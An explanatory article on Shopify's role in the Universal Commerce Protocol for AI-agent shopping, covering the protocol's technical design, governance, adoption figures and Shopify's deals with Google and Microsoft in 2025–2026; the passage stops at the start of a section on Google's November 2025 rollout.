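# Shopify's role in the Universal Commerce Protocol and its deals with Google and Microsoft

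## Shopify, AI shopping and the January 2026 announcements

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard for shopping through AI software, with published technical rules that any company may adopt. Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online stores, developed it with Google, and the two announced it on 11 January 2026. In its announcement that day, *The agentic commerce platform* (2026), Shopify also said that its merchants would soon sell in Google's Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search. Some were already selling in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Shopify also opened its product database to brands that have no Shopify store.

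### What Shopify sells, and to whom

Shopify sells merchants subscription software for running a shop. It includes an online storefront, a checkout, and a set of administrative pages (the "admin") for managing stock, orders and customers. The same software handles sales in physical stores, on social media and in AI chats.

Shopify's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US regulators, divides the company's revenue into two streams. "Subscription solutions" are mostly monthly fees, and "merchant solutions" are mostly charges for processing payments and converting currencies through Shopify's own payment service. In its 2025 results, Shopify (2026) reported revenue of $11.6 billion, of which $8.8 billion, about 76%, came from merchant solutions. Shopify therefore earns more when its merchants sell more, if the payments go through its service, so it has a direct interest in where an AI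 purchase is completed.

Shopify says only that it has "millions" of merchants, in more than 175 countries, with 44% of them in the United States. Most merchants are on the Basic or Grow plan, but most of the sales come from larger businesses on the Shopify Plus plan and enterprise contracts. Its customers include SKIMS, Supreme and Aldo. No merchant has ever brought in more than 5% of Shopify's revenue in a reporting period.

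Shopify measures its size by gross merchandise volume (GMV), the total value of orders placed through its platform, including shipping and value-added tax but net of refunds. GMV was $378 billion in 2025. *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (Rijo, 2026) reported merchant sales of $119.1 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 29% from a year earlier.

Shopify says its merchants made more than 14% of US online retail sales in 2025. It calculates that share by dividing its US gross merchandise volume, excluding in-store sales, by a total that combines Census Bureau data with internal estimates, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the figure. Even if the figure is only approximate, it explains why AI companies wanted to deal with Shopify. The sales are spread across a very large number of shops, few of them large. In November 2025, Digital Commerce 360 counted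 118 Shopify users among the 2,000 largest online retailers in North America. An AI company can negotiate directly with a retailer like Walmart but not with millions of small shops, which Shopify can connect all at once.

### Agents and the merchant of record

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes steps for a user, such as finding a product and filling a cart. Agentic commerce is the industry's name for shopping in which an agent does some or all of the finding, choosing and buying. Companies use the term both for a chatbot that recommends a pair of shoes and links to the shop and for one that completes the order.

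In August 2025, Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, gave investors an example of the fuller kind of AI shopping, Digital Commerce 360 reported. A shopper asks an agent for the best travel bag. The agent searches Shopify's database and displays the top products with live prices, descriptions and stock. The shopper adds one to a cart, continues the conversation, and later pays without leaving the chat.

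Google and Microsoft both promised retailers that they would be the merchant of record for such purchases. The merchant of record is the business legally responsible for a sale. It takes the payment and handles tax, refunds and disputes. If a shopper buys a suitcase from the Canadian brand Monos inside Gemini, and Monos is the merchant of record, the shopper's claim for a broken wheel is against Monos, not Google. *New tech and tools for retailers*, Google's launch post for UCP, uses the equivalent phrase "seller of record", and Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported the same assurance from Microsoft.

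The promise settles legal responsibility, but not who has the customer's attention. Axios' *Microsoft turns Copilot chats into a checkout lane* (2026) pointed out that if checkout happens inside an AI conversation, retailers risk losing their direct relationship with customers, while companies such as Microsoft gain leverage. BetaKit's *Shopify leans into agentic commerce with Google and Microsoft deals* noted a similar risk for Shopify, since agentic commerce could reduce visits to the stores that run on its software.

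Forecasts gave all of these companies a reason to move quickly. BetaKit cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that agentic shoppers could account for $190 billion to $385 billion of US online spending by 2030, or 10% to 20% of the market. That range is wide, and the estimate was made when few people could buy anything inside a chatbot.

### Why a common standard looked attractive

If 50 AI applications sold the goods of 50 retailers and each application needed its own technical link to each retailer, they would need 2,500 links (50 × 50). If all the applications and retailers adopted one standard, each would build a single connection to it, for a total of 100 (50 + 50). Adding another application would then take one new link instead of 50.

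Google made this its main technical argument. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026), the company's introduction to UCP for developers, describes an "N x N integration bottleneck" that forces businesses to build a custom connection for every place where they want to sell. Amit Handa, an engineering director at Google, repeated the argument that autumn in a presentation, *Universal Commerce Protocol* (Handa, 2026). He added that fragmentation also hampers AI models, because it is hard to train an agent across many incompatible shop systems.

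The multiplication overstates the work, because companies would build only the most profitable of the 2,500 links and leave the small shops out. A standard also reduces the number of links only to the extent that everyone picks the same one, and in January 2026 there were already two. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the payments company Stripe had published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025, so a retailer that wanted to sell through both ChatGPT and Gemini had to deal with two sets of rules.

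Counting links also leaves out how much work each link takes, and Shopify had more to contribute to that work than Google did. At the launch, Vanessa Lee, Shopify's vice-president of product, said that "every single checkout is unique" (Constellation Research, *Google launches agentic commerce tools, Universal Commerce Protocol, Gemini Enterprise*). A furniture shop needs the buyer to choose a delivery date and time, while a coffee seller may offer a subscription and have to ask how often to ship. Ilya Grigorik, an engineer at Shopify, wrote on the company's engineering blog that the rules for combining discounts "can rival the tax code". An agent that can only handle one item at one price with one shipping address will fail at many shops.

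OpenAI's experience suggests that the difficulty was real. In January 2026, BetaKit, citing reports by the technology publication The Information, wrote that trouble with product data appeared to have slowed OpenAI's shopping plans, and that its joint project with Shopify had taken a lot of manual work up front. That project connected only one AI company to one commerce platform, and both were eager to make it work.

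### Shopify's steps in 2025

Shopify spent 2025 building its own tools for AI shopping, before any shared standard with Google was public. The first was Shopify Catalog, a database of merchants' products in a standard form that AI applications can query. The AI Economy's *Shopify and Google Develop New Open Protocol* (2026) dates the catalog's launch to May 2025. Initially, only selected partners had access to it.

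Two other tools handled the later steps of a purchase. AlternativeTo's *Shopify unveils agentic commerce APIs for AI-driven shopping in conversational apps* (August 2025) describes Universal Cart as holding products from several merchants at once, including shops outside Shopify, and grouping them by seller. Shopify released Checkout Kit in 2024 so that merchants could put the Shopify checkout into their own mobile apps. By August 2025 Microsoft was using it to show merchants' checkouts inside Copilot, so the Microsoft deal of January 2026 extended an existing connection. By November 2025 Shopify was offering Catalog, Universal Cart and Checkout Kit to AI developers as a single toolkit called Commerce for Agents.

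Shopify's best-known partnership of 2025 was with OpenAI. On 29 September, according to PPC Land's *PayPal teams with Microsoft to enable purchases inside Copilot*, OpenAI launched instant checkout in ChatGPT, with Stripe processing the payments and Etsy and Shopify merchants as the sellers. ACP launched at the same time. But in January 2026 The AI Economy still described ACP as open to US Etsy sellers, with Shopify's merchants to follow. By late March, according to eCommerce Fastlane's *The Week Agentic Commerce Stopped Being Theoretical*, Shopify's merchants could show their products in ChatGPT, but shoppers completed the purchase on the merchant's own store.

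On 10 December 2025 Shopify introduced Agentic Storefronts, settings for sending a merchant's products to AI chat services, starting with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. In an interview for The AI Economy's *How Shopify Is Turning AI Into a Strategic Advantage for Merchants*, Lee said it was meant to address merchants' worries about whether their products would appear in conversations they could not see, and whether the AI would describe their brand accurately. Merchants check their product information once, in the Shopify admin, and Shopify passes it on to each service. The same day, Shopify opened Catalog to developers in general because, Lee said, smaller developers might also come up with new ways to shop, not only companies like Microsoft and Perplexity.

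### The announcements of 8 and 11 January 2026

Microsoft moved first, launching Copilot Checkout on 8 January, which lets shoppers complete a purchase inside Copilot without visiting the retailer's website. PayPal (2026) announced its part in the launch the same day. Axios reported that the feature was live in the United States, with links to Shopify, PayPal, Stripe and Etsy. Microsoft's *Conversations that convert* described the rollout slightly more cautiously, as just beginning on Copilot.com, with more retailers to join during the month.

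The rest came three days later, at the annual show of the National Retail Federation (NRF), the US retail trade association. The show is held at the Javits Center in New York, and TBPN Digest's *Shopify's Harley Finkelstein* (2026) put the attendance at roughly 40,000. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented UCP there on 11 January. In the published version of his speech, *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail* (Pichai, 2026), he acknowledged that his audience might wonder why the industry needed another protocol. He answered that it needed one that works at global scale and allows for the complications of real purchases.

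Shopify and Google described the authorship of UCP differently. Shopify called it a standard "co-developed by Shopify and Google", while Google listed Shopify first among five development partners, which also included Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. More than 20 other companies endorsed it, including Visa, Mastercard, Best Buy and Stripe. Stripe had written the rival ACP with OpenAI only months before, so its endorsement suggests that it expected to support both protocols.

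On 11 January, developers could read the UCP specification and build on it, but shoppers could not yet use it to buy from Shopify merchants in AI Mode or Gemini. Google said that checkout would arrive "soon" for eligible US retailers, with payment through Google Pay. Shopify named Monos, Gymshark and Everlane as brands that would sell there. The Shopify merchants Keen, a shoe company, and Pura Vida, a jewellery brand, were already using Microsoft's new checkout.

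Shopify also announced the Agentic plan, which lets brands that run their online stores on another company's software list their products in Shopify Catalog. Shopify then offers those products in the AI chats it connects to and in Shop, its own shopping app. Previously, a brand needed a Shopify store to get into Catalog. BetaKit wrote that the plan might also win new customers for Shopify's main business.

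### How the pieces fit

The January announcements covered a standard (UCP), two sales channels (Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot) and a product database (Catalog). For example, a shopper who asks AI Mode for a light suitcase might see a Monos case, whose data Agentic Storefronts sends from Catalog to Google. When the shopper presses the buy button in AI Mode, UCP carries the purchase details between Google's system and the shop's, and Monos fulfils the order as merchant of record. Copilot uses product data from the same database and the buyer pays through Copilot Checkout, but Shopify's January announcement tied UCP only to the Google channel. Each piece can also work without the others. Target can adopt UCP without working with Shopify, and a brand on the Agentic plan can reach Copilot through Catalog without running a Shopify store. Shopify fully controls only the database. Any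 competitor may use the standard, and Google and Microsoft decide what shoppers see in their channels.

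## How the Universal Commerce Protocol works and what Shopify put into it

Under UCP, a shop and an AI agent each publish a file that lists what their software can do, and a purchase uses only the functions that appear in both files. The two companies do not need to have dealt with each other before. The shop's server calculates prices, discounts and tax, while the agent passes along the buyer's choices. If the agent cannot handle part of the purchase, the shop provides a link to its checkout page, where the buyer finishes the order.

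Shopify's contributions to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) include a way to show a shop's checkout page inside an AI application and a method for paying with Shop Pay, Shopify's digital wallet. Shopify also turned on UCP for the stores it hosts, which seem to make up most of the shops that an unfamiliar agent can find through the protocol.

### Service, capabilities and extensions

UCP describes a purchase in three layers. A service covers a whole kind of business, such as shopping. Grigorik writes on Shopify's engineering blog that the shopping service defines the checkout session, the items in it, the totals, the status and the messages a shop sends. A capability is one function within a service, such as checkout, the product catalogue or order tracking. An extension is an optional addition to a capability. Discounts are an extension of checkout, and so is fulfillment, which covers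 shipping and pickup. UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the part of the specification on checkout, makes fulfillment optional because a shop that sells only downloads has nothing to deliver.

Grigorik says UCP is layered because retailers differ too much for one fixed set of rules. He compares it with TCP/IP, the layered rules that carry internet traffic, and argues that protocols built in one piece become too rigid to change. UCP's developers could, for example, add delivery windows to the fulfillment extension without changing the core checkout rules. A merchant with unusual needs can also write its own extension.

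It does not need permission from Google or Shopify to do so, because names in UCP begin with the owner's web domain, with its parts in reverse order. `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout` belongs to the owner of ucp.dev, and only the owner of loyaltyprovider.com, an invented company in Grigorik's post, can publish `com.loyaltyprovider.points`. UCP's specification requires agents to check this by reversing the parts of the web host that serves an extension's definition and rejecting the extension if its name does not begin with the result. The check shows who published an extension, but not whether it is safe or works properly.

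The identifier for Shop Pay, Shopify's own payment method, had to change to match the domain that hosts its definition. In the example Handa and Gupta published in January, the identifier was `com.shopify.shop_pay`, but the definition was on shopify.dev. An agent that follows the current rule would reject that combination, because the identifier would have to start with `dev.shopify`, the reverse of shopify.dev. The August version of the specification uses `dev.shopify.shop_pay`.

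### Matching two profiles

A merchant publishes its profile at a fixed location on its website, `/.well-known/ucp`, so an agent that has the shop's domain name can find it. The profile is a short document in JSON, a text format for data. It lists the merchant's services and capabilities, the payment methods it accepts, and the keys for checking its digital signatures.

The profile also specifies where the agent should send requests and in what form. UCP allows ordinary web requests, the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to connect language models to outside tools), Google's Agent2Agent protocol, and embedded web pages. However, *The State of Agentic Commerce* (2026), a survey of live profiles, found almost no use of Agent2Agent in April 2026.

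The agent has a profile too. Every request it sends includes the profile's address, and the merchant's server downloads the profile to see what the agent supports. A shop can therefore deal with an unfamiliar agent without registering it first. But UCP's specification lets merchants set stricter rules and recommends that they keep a list of approved agents.

The merchant's server then works out what the two profiles have in common:

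1. It keeps every capability and extension whose name appears in both profiles.
2. For each one, it selects the latest version that both sides list. If they share no version, it drops the function.
3. It removes any extension that no longer has a capability to extend.
4. It repeats step 3 until nothing more drops out.

Suppose a flower shop offers checkout, discounts, delivery and a loyalty programme, and an agent supports everything except the loyalty programme.

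| Function | Shop | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout` | Yes | Yes | Active |
| `dev.ucp.shopping.discount` | Yes | Yes | Active |
| `dev.ucp.shopping.fulfillment` | Yes | Yes | Active |
| `com.loyaltyprovider.points` | Yes | No | Drops out |

The purchase goes ahead, but the agent receives no information about points, so the buyer cannot redeem them in the chat. Grigorik presents this as a strength, because one unsupported feature does not block the sale. However, a regular customer may miss a benefit without being told about it.

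UCP has two partial remedies. The first is identity linking, a separate capability that lets buyers connect their existing account at a shop to the agent. The second is a loyalty extension, which *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) lists among UCP's standard extensions as of September 2026. Agents are more likely to support a standard extension than one from a single loyalty company.

If the agent supported neither checkout nor carts, discounts would drop out too, because they would have nothing to extend. When no shared features remain, the shop's server reports that the two sides are incompatible, and it can add a link to the shop's website so the buyer can shop there directly.

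### The flower-shop order

Handa and Gupta worked through a small order in their launch post, using sample software for a flower shop. The agent first downloads the shop's profile, which lists checkout, discounts and fulfillment, along with Shop Pay, Google Pay and a dummy payment method for testing.

The agent then asks the shop to open a checkout session for one bouquet of red roses. Its request contains the product's ID, the quantity, and the buyer's name and email address, but no price. The shop's server looks up the price and returns a session ID and a total of 3500. UCP amounts are in the currency's smallest unit, here cents, so 3500 means $35.00. Whole numbers avoid the small rounding errors that computers make with decimal fractions.

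Next, the agent sends the session back with the discount code 10OFF. The server takes off 10%, or 350 cents, and returns a new total:

3500 − 350 = 3150, or $31.50.

The agent does not need the rules behind the discount. At a real shop, a discount code might exclude sale items or clash with another offer, and the shop's server would work that out before returning a total. UCP therefore leaves the discount rules, which Grigorik compared to the tax code, on the merchant's server.

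Each request also carries a unique key. If the connection fails and the agent resends the request, the server uses the key to recognise the repeat and does not place the order twice.

The walkthrough shows the format of the messages but stops before payment. It also simplifies the shop, whose server marks the session as ready to complete even though nobody has supplied a delivery address.

### When the buyer has to take over

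The merchant's server gives each checkout session a status, which determines what the agent should do next. Three of these apply before the agent submits an order:

- `incomplete`: information is missing or wrong, and the agent should try to correct it.
- `requires_escalation`: the shop needs something that only the buyer can provide.
- `ready_for_complete`: the shop has everything it needs, and the agent can submit the order.

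After that, the session moves to `complete_in_progress` and then `completed`. It can also become `canceled`, for example if it expires. A session lasts six hours unless the shop sets another limit.

The session includes messages that describe any problems. UCP's checkout rules include an example with three problems: a phone number in the wrong format, a delivery slot the buyer has not chosen, and an order above $500 that needs extra verification. The agent should correct the phone number first, then hand the checkout to the buyer, who chooses the slot and approves the order.

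For example, a buyer might ask an agent for a sofa. The agent opens a checkout session and supplies the address, but the shop also needs a delivery date, and its UCP connection has no function for choosing one. The shop's server sets the status to `requires_escalation` and returns a link called `continue_url`. The buyer follows the link to the shop's checkout page, picks a date and pays. The specification recommends, but does not require, that the page already contain the sofa and the address.

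Grigorik expects some of these hand-overs to disappear. If the furniture shop and the agent both adopt an extension for delivery dates, the agent can ask about the date in the chat. He thinks other purchases will always need a person because of regulations or a merchant's own policies.

The link is also a fallback for legal warnings. In another example from UCP's rules, a jar of nut butter has an allergen notice. The AI application must show the notice next to the product and must not let the buyer dismiss it. If the application cannot do that, it must send the buyer to the merchant's page.

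Agents can also pass on claims about a buyer, for example that the buyer has the shop's own credit card and qualifies for a lower price. The shop may show that price during the session, but it must verify the claim before accepting the order. If the buyer then pays with a different card, the shop returns an error, and the agent either asks for the right card or gives up the lower price.

Even when a session is `ready_for_complete`, the agent normally may not place the order alone. It has to bring the buyer to a trusted screen that works the same way every time, where the buyer reviews and confirms the order. The exception is a purchase that uses the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's system of signed records of what a buyer has authorised.

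### Payment handlers and Shop Pay

UCP distinguishes between what a buyer pays with, such as a Visa card, and the method for processing the payment, called a payment handler. A handler is a set of published instructions, usually from the payment company. Google publishes one for Google Pay, and Shopify publishes one for Shop Pay. A new payment service can publish its own, and merchants and agents can adopt it without any change to UCP.

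Grigorik explains the design by noting that merchants have spent years choosing payment companies and tuning their fraud checks, while buyers have saved cards and favourite wallets. Handlers let both sides state what they can use, and the available options can differ from one cart to the next.

UCP's specification divides a payment into three steps:

1. The shop's server lists the handlers that it accepts for this cart. It has to leave out unsuitable ones, such as a pay-later service for a subscription.
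2. The agent's software contacts the payment company, which returns a token, a coded substitute for the card details.
3. The agent sends the token to the shop, and the shop uses it to collect the money through its usual payment company.

The agent should never handle the actual card number. Card data is expensive to protect, and companies that store or transmit it have to meet the card industry's security rules, so this arrangement spares AI companies some work and risk.

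The handler lets Shopify offer Shop Pay in AI applications that other companies run. If the merchant accepts Shop Pay and the agent supports its handler, the buyer can choose Shop Pay alongside Google Pay. A merchant can state the order in which it wants payment methods to appear, and one example in the specification puts Shop Pay ahead of Google Pay. But the company that runs the agent can show them in a different order.

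Tokens protect card numbers, but they do not prove that a message came from the right company. Angie Jones raises this problem in an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that works on open standards for AI agents. She cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities across three agentic commerce platforms, caused by weak checks during payment. Jones does not name the platforms, so the figure can't be used to judge UCP's security. UCP requires merchants to sign the order updates they send to agents, but only recommends that merchants verify the agents that contact them.

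Those order updates are a separate capability, `dev.ucp.shopping.order`. When something changes, the merchant's server sends a message to a web address listed in the agent's profile. PPC Land gives shipment tracking and delivery confirmation as examples. A buyer could then ask the AI assistant where a parcel is instead of looking for the shop's emails, although the merchant still has to send its own confirmation email.

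### Embedded checkout

The Embedded Checkout Protocol loads the merchant's checkout page inside the AI application, so the conversation isn't interrupted by a link to a separate website. It is the part of UCP that most clearly comes from Shopify. Grigorik traces it to Checkout Kit, Shopify's earlier tool for mobile apps. UCP's *Embedded Checkout* (2026) was part of the first release on 11 January.

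Shopify's developer guide, *Embedded Checkout Protocol*, describes how an AI application displays a checkout page. When a session needs the buyer's input, the application adds settings to `continue_url` and opens the page in a web view, a browser window inside an app. The page sends a message that it is ready and stays blank until the application replies. After the buyer goes through the checkout and pays, the page sends the application the order number.

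The application can take over certain steps from the shop's page. If it takes over addresses, a buyer who wants to change the delivery address sees the addresses saved in the application instead of an empty form on the shop's page. The application can also take over the choice of card and the fingerprint or PIN check that authorises the payment.

Merchants benefit because their whole checkout runs, including features that UCP has no extension for. The furniture shop's calendar would work without anyone translating it into UCP's format. AI companies, however, give up part of the screen to a page they did not design.

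In January, a merchant that offered embedded checkout through UCP offered it for every `continue_url`. Under the August version of UCP, the merchant confirms for each checkout whether embedding is available and which steps the application may take over.

Shopify also claims a more general contribution. Lee said at the launch that the company had put into UCP what it had learned over decades of building checkouts for retailers (quoted in PPC Land). Outsiders cannot measure this contribution, but the hand-over to the buyer is consistent with Lee's claim because it handles purchases that do not follow the standard pattern. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, and Grigorik discussed the hand-over as one of the protocol's basic building blocks in a recorded conversation, *Tobi Lütke x Ilya Grigorik* (2026).

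### Who may complete an order at a Shopify store

UCP lets an agent submit an order once the buyer has confirmed it, but most agents cannot do this at Shopify stores. According to Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, another developer guide, agents with general access prepare the order and then send the buyer to `continue_url` to complete it.

The guide's sample order is for two sweaters at $89 each, delivered to Brooklyn. The server returns a subtotal of $178.00, shipping of $5.00, tax of $14.66 and a total of $197.66. The session's status is `requires_escalation`, even though it lists no errors and nothing appears to be missing.

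The reason is Shopify's rules for agents, not the order itself. Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP* reserves direct completion for agents in its higher "trust tiers". Elsewhere in its documentation, Shopify says agents need its permission to complete a checkout.

CartAI, which makes checkout software for AI agents, ran into the restriction at live Shopify stores and described the problem on Shopify's developer forum in *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*. Its agent could search for products, build a cart and open a checkout, and the session reached `ready_for_complete`. The first attempts to complete an order failed because they did not include the buyer's IP address in the form Shopify required. CartAI had not found that form in the documentation, but a reply on the forum supplied it.

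On the next attempt, Shopify's server accepted the request as valid but returned the error `checkout_completion_ineligible`, changed the status to `requires_escalation`, and directed the agent to the merchant's storefront. CartAI compared the profiles of several merchants and found no difference that would explain the refusal. It asked whether the limit depended on the merchant, the agent's trust tier or something in the agent's profile, and whether an agent could find out in advance. It repeated the question later and received no answer.

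Judging by Shopify's documentation, the trust tier is the most likely explanation. If so, the merchants' profiles could not have revealed it. Shopify has reason to be careful, since an unknown agent might place fraudulent orders or buy the wrong thing. But UCP defines `ready_for_complete` as a state in which the agent can finish the order, and CartAI's agent could not, which became clear only when it tried. Any developer can use the open protocol to build an agent that prepares orders for Shopify's merchants, but Shopify decides which agents may complete them.

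### Two accounts of who developed UCP

At the launch, Shopify presented UCP as joint work with Google, while Google counted Shopify as one of five partners. Grigorik described the other four, all retailers, only as supporters. Google's wording has also varied. Handa and Gupta wrote that Google had developed UCP "in collaboration with" the five, but their post ends by saying that more than 20 partners "co-developed and endorsed" it. In *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates*, Gupta (2026) wrote that Google had co-developed the protocol "with the industry".

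UCP's own records fit Shopify's version better. UCP's (2026) list of changes for the first release includes work from accounts in the names of Grigorik and Handa. The changes from Grigorik's account define maturity levels for capabilities, and those from Handa's reorganise the governance rules. UCP's *Announcements* (2026) also describes Google and Shopify as the existing permanent members of the project's Governing Council when Stripe joined in April. None of the four retailers was a permanent member.

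Jones, writing for AAIF, also names Google and Shopify as the developers, with help from several large retailers. But AAIF has ties to Shopify: Grigorik co-chairs its working group on agentic commerce with Rahul Bansal of OpenAI. The evidence supports calling Shopify a co-developer, but apart from embedded checkout and Shop Pay, it does not show how much of the design each company contributed.

### Licence, councils and versions

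Rijo reports that UCP carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy it, change it and build commercial products on it for free. However, two councils have most of the influence over what the next version contains.

The Governing Council oversees the project. According to UCP's announcements, Stripe joined Google and Shopify on the council on 28 April 2026, and the project also added two more elected seats. The Tech Council, which issues new versions of the specification, expanded to 16 seats on 24 April and added members from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Stripe and Salesforce. Rijo counted ten filled seats after the expansion, with Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair as the founding companies.

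A seat on the council does not commit a company to using UCP. Amazon joined eight months after blocking the crawlers of several AI companies, including Google, from its site. It may have joined only to influence a standard that its competitors were adopting.

The project has also moved beyond shops. It formed technical councils for food in July, lodging in August and payments in September, and published draft rules for hotel bookings on 25 September. Google sits on all these three councils, while Shopify sits only on the payments council, with companies such as PayPal, Adyen and Stripe. Shopify's knowledge of shop checkouts may matter less as UCP spreads to restaurants and hotels.

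UCP names its versions by date. The first came out on 11 January 2026, and others followed on 23 January, 8 April and 25 August. The April version was by far the largest up to that point. Fisher, in *UCP v2026-04-08 Spec Update*, counted 26 new features and six breaking changes, which can stop existing software from working until someone updates it. The main addition was the cart, which lets an agent collect items during a conversation before starting a checkout.

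The latest version, from August, added features for grocery shopping and a newer security check for card payments. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* noted that it also brought further breaking changes.

For example, in January the keys for checking digital signatures were in the main section of a profile, under the name `signing_keys`. The April version moved them out of that section, and the August version calls them `keys`. A retailer that runs its own UCP software has to make these changes itself, but Shopify makes them for its merchants. According to the notice announcing Shopify's support for the August version, merchants did not have to do anything and the set of capabilities had not changed. The stores therefore gained compatibility with newer agents but none of the new functions.

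### Twenty-six sites or every Shopify store

By September 2026, Shopify, which has millions of merchants, had switched UCP on for its stores. Rijo was still using a count from May that made UCP look like a failure. PPC Land's *Only 26 sites have implemented UCP* (2026) had reported that just 26 of more than 3 million websites had adopted the protocol, none of them belonging to the large companies that had backed the launch.

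The number comes from Originality.ai, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. *UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol), Agentic Commerce Adoption*, by the company's founder, Gillham (2026), introduced an online dashboard that tracks adoption. According to PPC Land, Originality.ai used the PublicWWW service to search the 3 million sites for the text `/.well-known/ucp`.

PublicWWW is a search engine for the source code of web pages, so it would miss a shop that publishes a UCP profile at the right address but doesn't mention that address on its pages. To find out whether a shop has a profile, a researcher needs to request the file itself.

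*The State of Agentic Commerce*, a survey that drew on live profiles, had already reported in April that 99.4% of the stores in its directory had moved to the newest version of UCP and only 26 had not. (It is a coincidence that this number is also 26.) If those 26 stores made up the remaining 0.6%, the directory held roughly 4,300 stores (26 ÷ 0.006). Originality.ai's count was therefore much too low on the day it came out.

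The number of profiles probably rose again in June. *UCP profile* (2026), by the website-testing company Lumar, reports that Shopify turned UCP on by default for every store on 17 June. *Shopify Editions*, a guide to that season's new Shopify features by the agency Charle, refers only to every "eligible" merchant. Some Shopify stores probably had profiles before then, because thousands of independent shops are unlikely to have updated their software within weeks of the April release, while a platform that hosts them could have done it centrally.

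On 22 August, Lumar requested the profile directly from 12 websites and found it on four, all hosted by Shopify: Fenty Beauty, Steve Madden, Allbirds and Gymshark. Target, Walmart, Wayfair, Etsy and Nike had no profile. Twelve sites are too few to estimate how many shops use UCP, but the result suggests that the retailers named as co-developers had not opened their shops to agents in general.

Those retailers may still use UCP in private. Target and Walmart both announced that shoppers could buy from them in Google's AI products, and PPC Land points out that such a connection need not involve a public file. Without one, the connection would help only Google, because other companies' agents couldn't discover it. In 2026, the stores an agent could reach through UCP without a private arrangement were mostly Shopify's. A profile on one of those stores shows that Shopify has turned the protocol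 on there, but not that the merchant asked for it or that an agent has ever brought the store an order.

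## The Google deal: selling in AI Mode and Gemini

By December 2026, shoppers in the United States and Canada could buy from some Shopify merchants inside AI Mode and the Gemini app, but Google still chose which merchants took part.

### The public terms

Shopify told merchants in January that they would manage their Google sales from the Shopify admin, alongside those from ChatGPT and Copilot. The first brands it named were Monos, Gymshark and Everlane. Victor Tam, Monos's chief executive, described the deal mainly as a way for people to discover the brand, since its products could appear just as someone was asking about them.

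Shopify merchants also became eligible for Direct Offers, a Google Ads pilot that shows discounts in AI Mode, though Shopify said that only "select merchants" could use it at first.

The announcements did not include the commercial terms, such as any commission on sales, any payments between the two companies, the length of the deal, or any limits on how Google may use data from the purchases. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what Google gave Shopify for access to its merchants' products, or whether other commerce platforms could get the same terms.

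### From a question to an order

Google's example for developers, in the launch post by Handa and Gupta, is a shopper who asks for a lightweight suitcase for a trip. Suppose that Monos is taking part and sells a suitable case. Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, a help page for shoppers, describes how the purchase would go:

1. Gemini looks for suitcases in the Shopping Graph, Google's database of product listings. It shows them as cards with pictures and can compare them by weight, material and price.
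2. If the Monos case is eligible, its card has a "Buy" button. When the shopper presses it, Google may first offer to link the shopper's account at the shop.
3. Google opens an order page and fills in the delivery address and card from Google Pay. The shopper must have saved both beforehand.
4. The shopper checks the order and selects "Pay with GPay". Google's system passes the order to the shop through UCP, and the shop collects the money.
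5. Monos emails a confirmation and ships the case. The shopper can follow the order on a Google page called "My orders".

As merchant of record, Monos handles cancellations, returns and faulty goods. Deleting an order from "My orders" removes it from the list but doesn't cancel it.

Google's help page describes checkout on a Google Pay screen. UCP also allows the merchant's own checkout page to open inside Gemini, which Shopify's term for the arrangement, an "embedded experience", might suggest. Google's choice of payment methods also favours its own wallet. In January, Google said it would add PayPal later, and in May it promised pay-later options from Affirm and Klarna within Google Pay. Neither announcement mentioned Shop Pay, although Shopify had written a UCP payment handler for it.

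According to Google's help page for merchants, the feature uses the actual card numbers that shoppers have stored in Google Wallet, rather than the substitute numbers some digital wallets use. Google encrypts the details, and the merchant's payment company must be able to accept them from Google Pay.

Google learns more about the shopper than Monos does. Google has the conversation, including any suitcases the shopper rejected, as well as the address, payment method, order total and delivery status. Monos gets the order and the contact details needed to fulfil it. If the shopper had used Monos's own website, Monos could have seen which cases they looked at before choosing one, but Google does not promise merchants a record of the comparisons shoppers make in Gemini.

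Linking accounts gives Google still more information, including who a shop's regular customers are. Shoppers get member prices and loyalty points in exchange for letting Google see their loyalty information and manage their orders.

### What a merchant needs

A merchant needs an active account with Google Merchant Center, which retailers use to send Google the product data for its ads and shopping listings. Shopify merchants can connect to it with the Google & YouTube app, which copies their products to Merchant Center and keeps prices and stock up to date. Shopify's *Google AI shopping* also advises them to complete their product details, collect reviews and fix listings that Google has rejected.

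Those steps can get a suitcase into AI Mode's results, but to add a "Buy" button, merchants must also apply to Google through an interest form and complete the technical setup. They also need an account in Google's console for Google Pay and Wallet. Google shows the button only on products labeled `native_commerce` in the merchant's data. Shopify says its merchants do not need a custom integration, so it presumably handles much of the technical work that Google asks of other retailers.

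Google excludes some digital goods and goods that require an identity check, such as alcohol and tobacco, so a wine shop that meets every other requirement still cannot sell its wine in Gemini.

According to The Paypers' *Shopify launches Agentic Storefronts across major AI platforms*, brands on Shopify's Agentic plan that want to sell through Google must link their Merchant Center account through the Google & YouTube app and give their consent, in addition to adding their products to Shopify Catalog.

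Shopify seemed to treat Google differently from its other AI channels. In a notice to developers on 11 May, *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (2026), Shopify said that Catalog made products automatically accessible to channels "like ChatGPT, Shop, and Copilot". Those were only examples, so the omission of Google proves little, but it is consistent with Google's separate requirements.

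### The rollout from November 2025

Google was already buying from some Shopify merchants through its "agentic checkout" before UCP existed. Rijo dates the feature's launch to 13 November 2025. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* lists the first sellers as Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and "select Shopify merchants".

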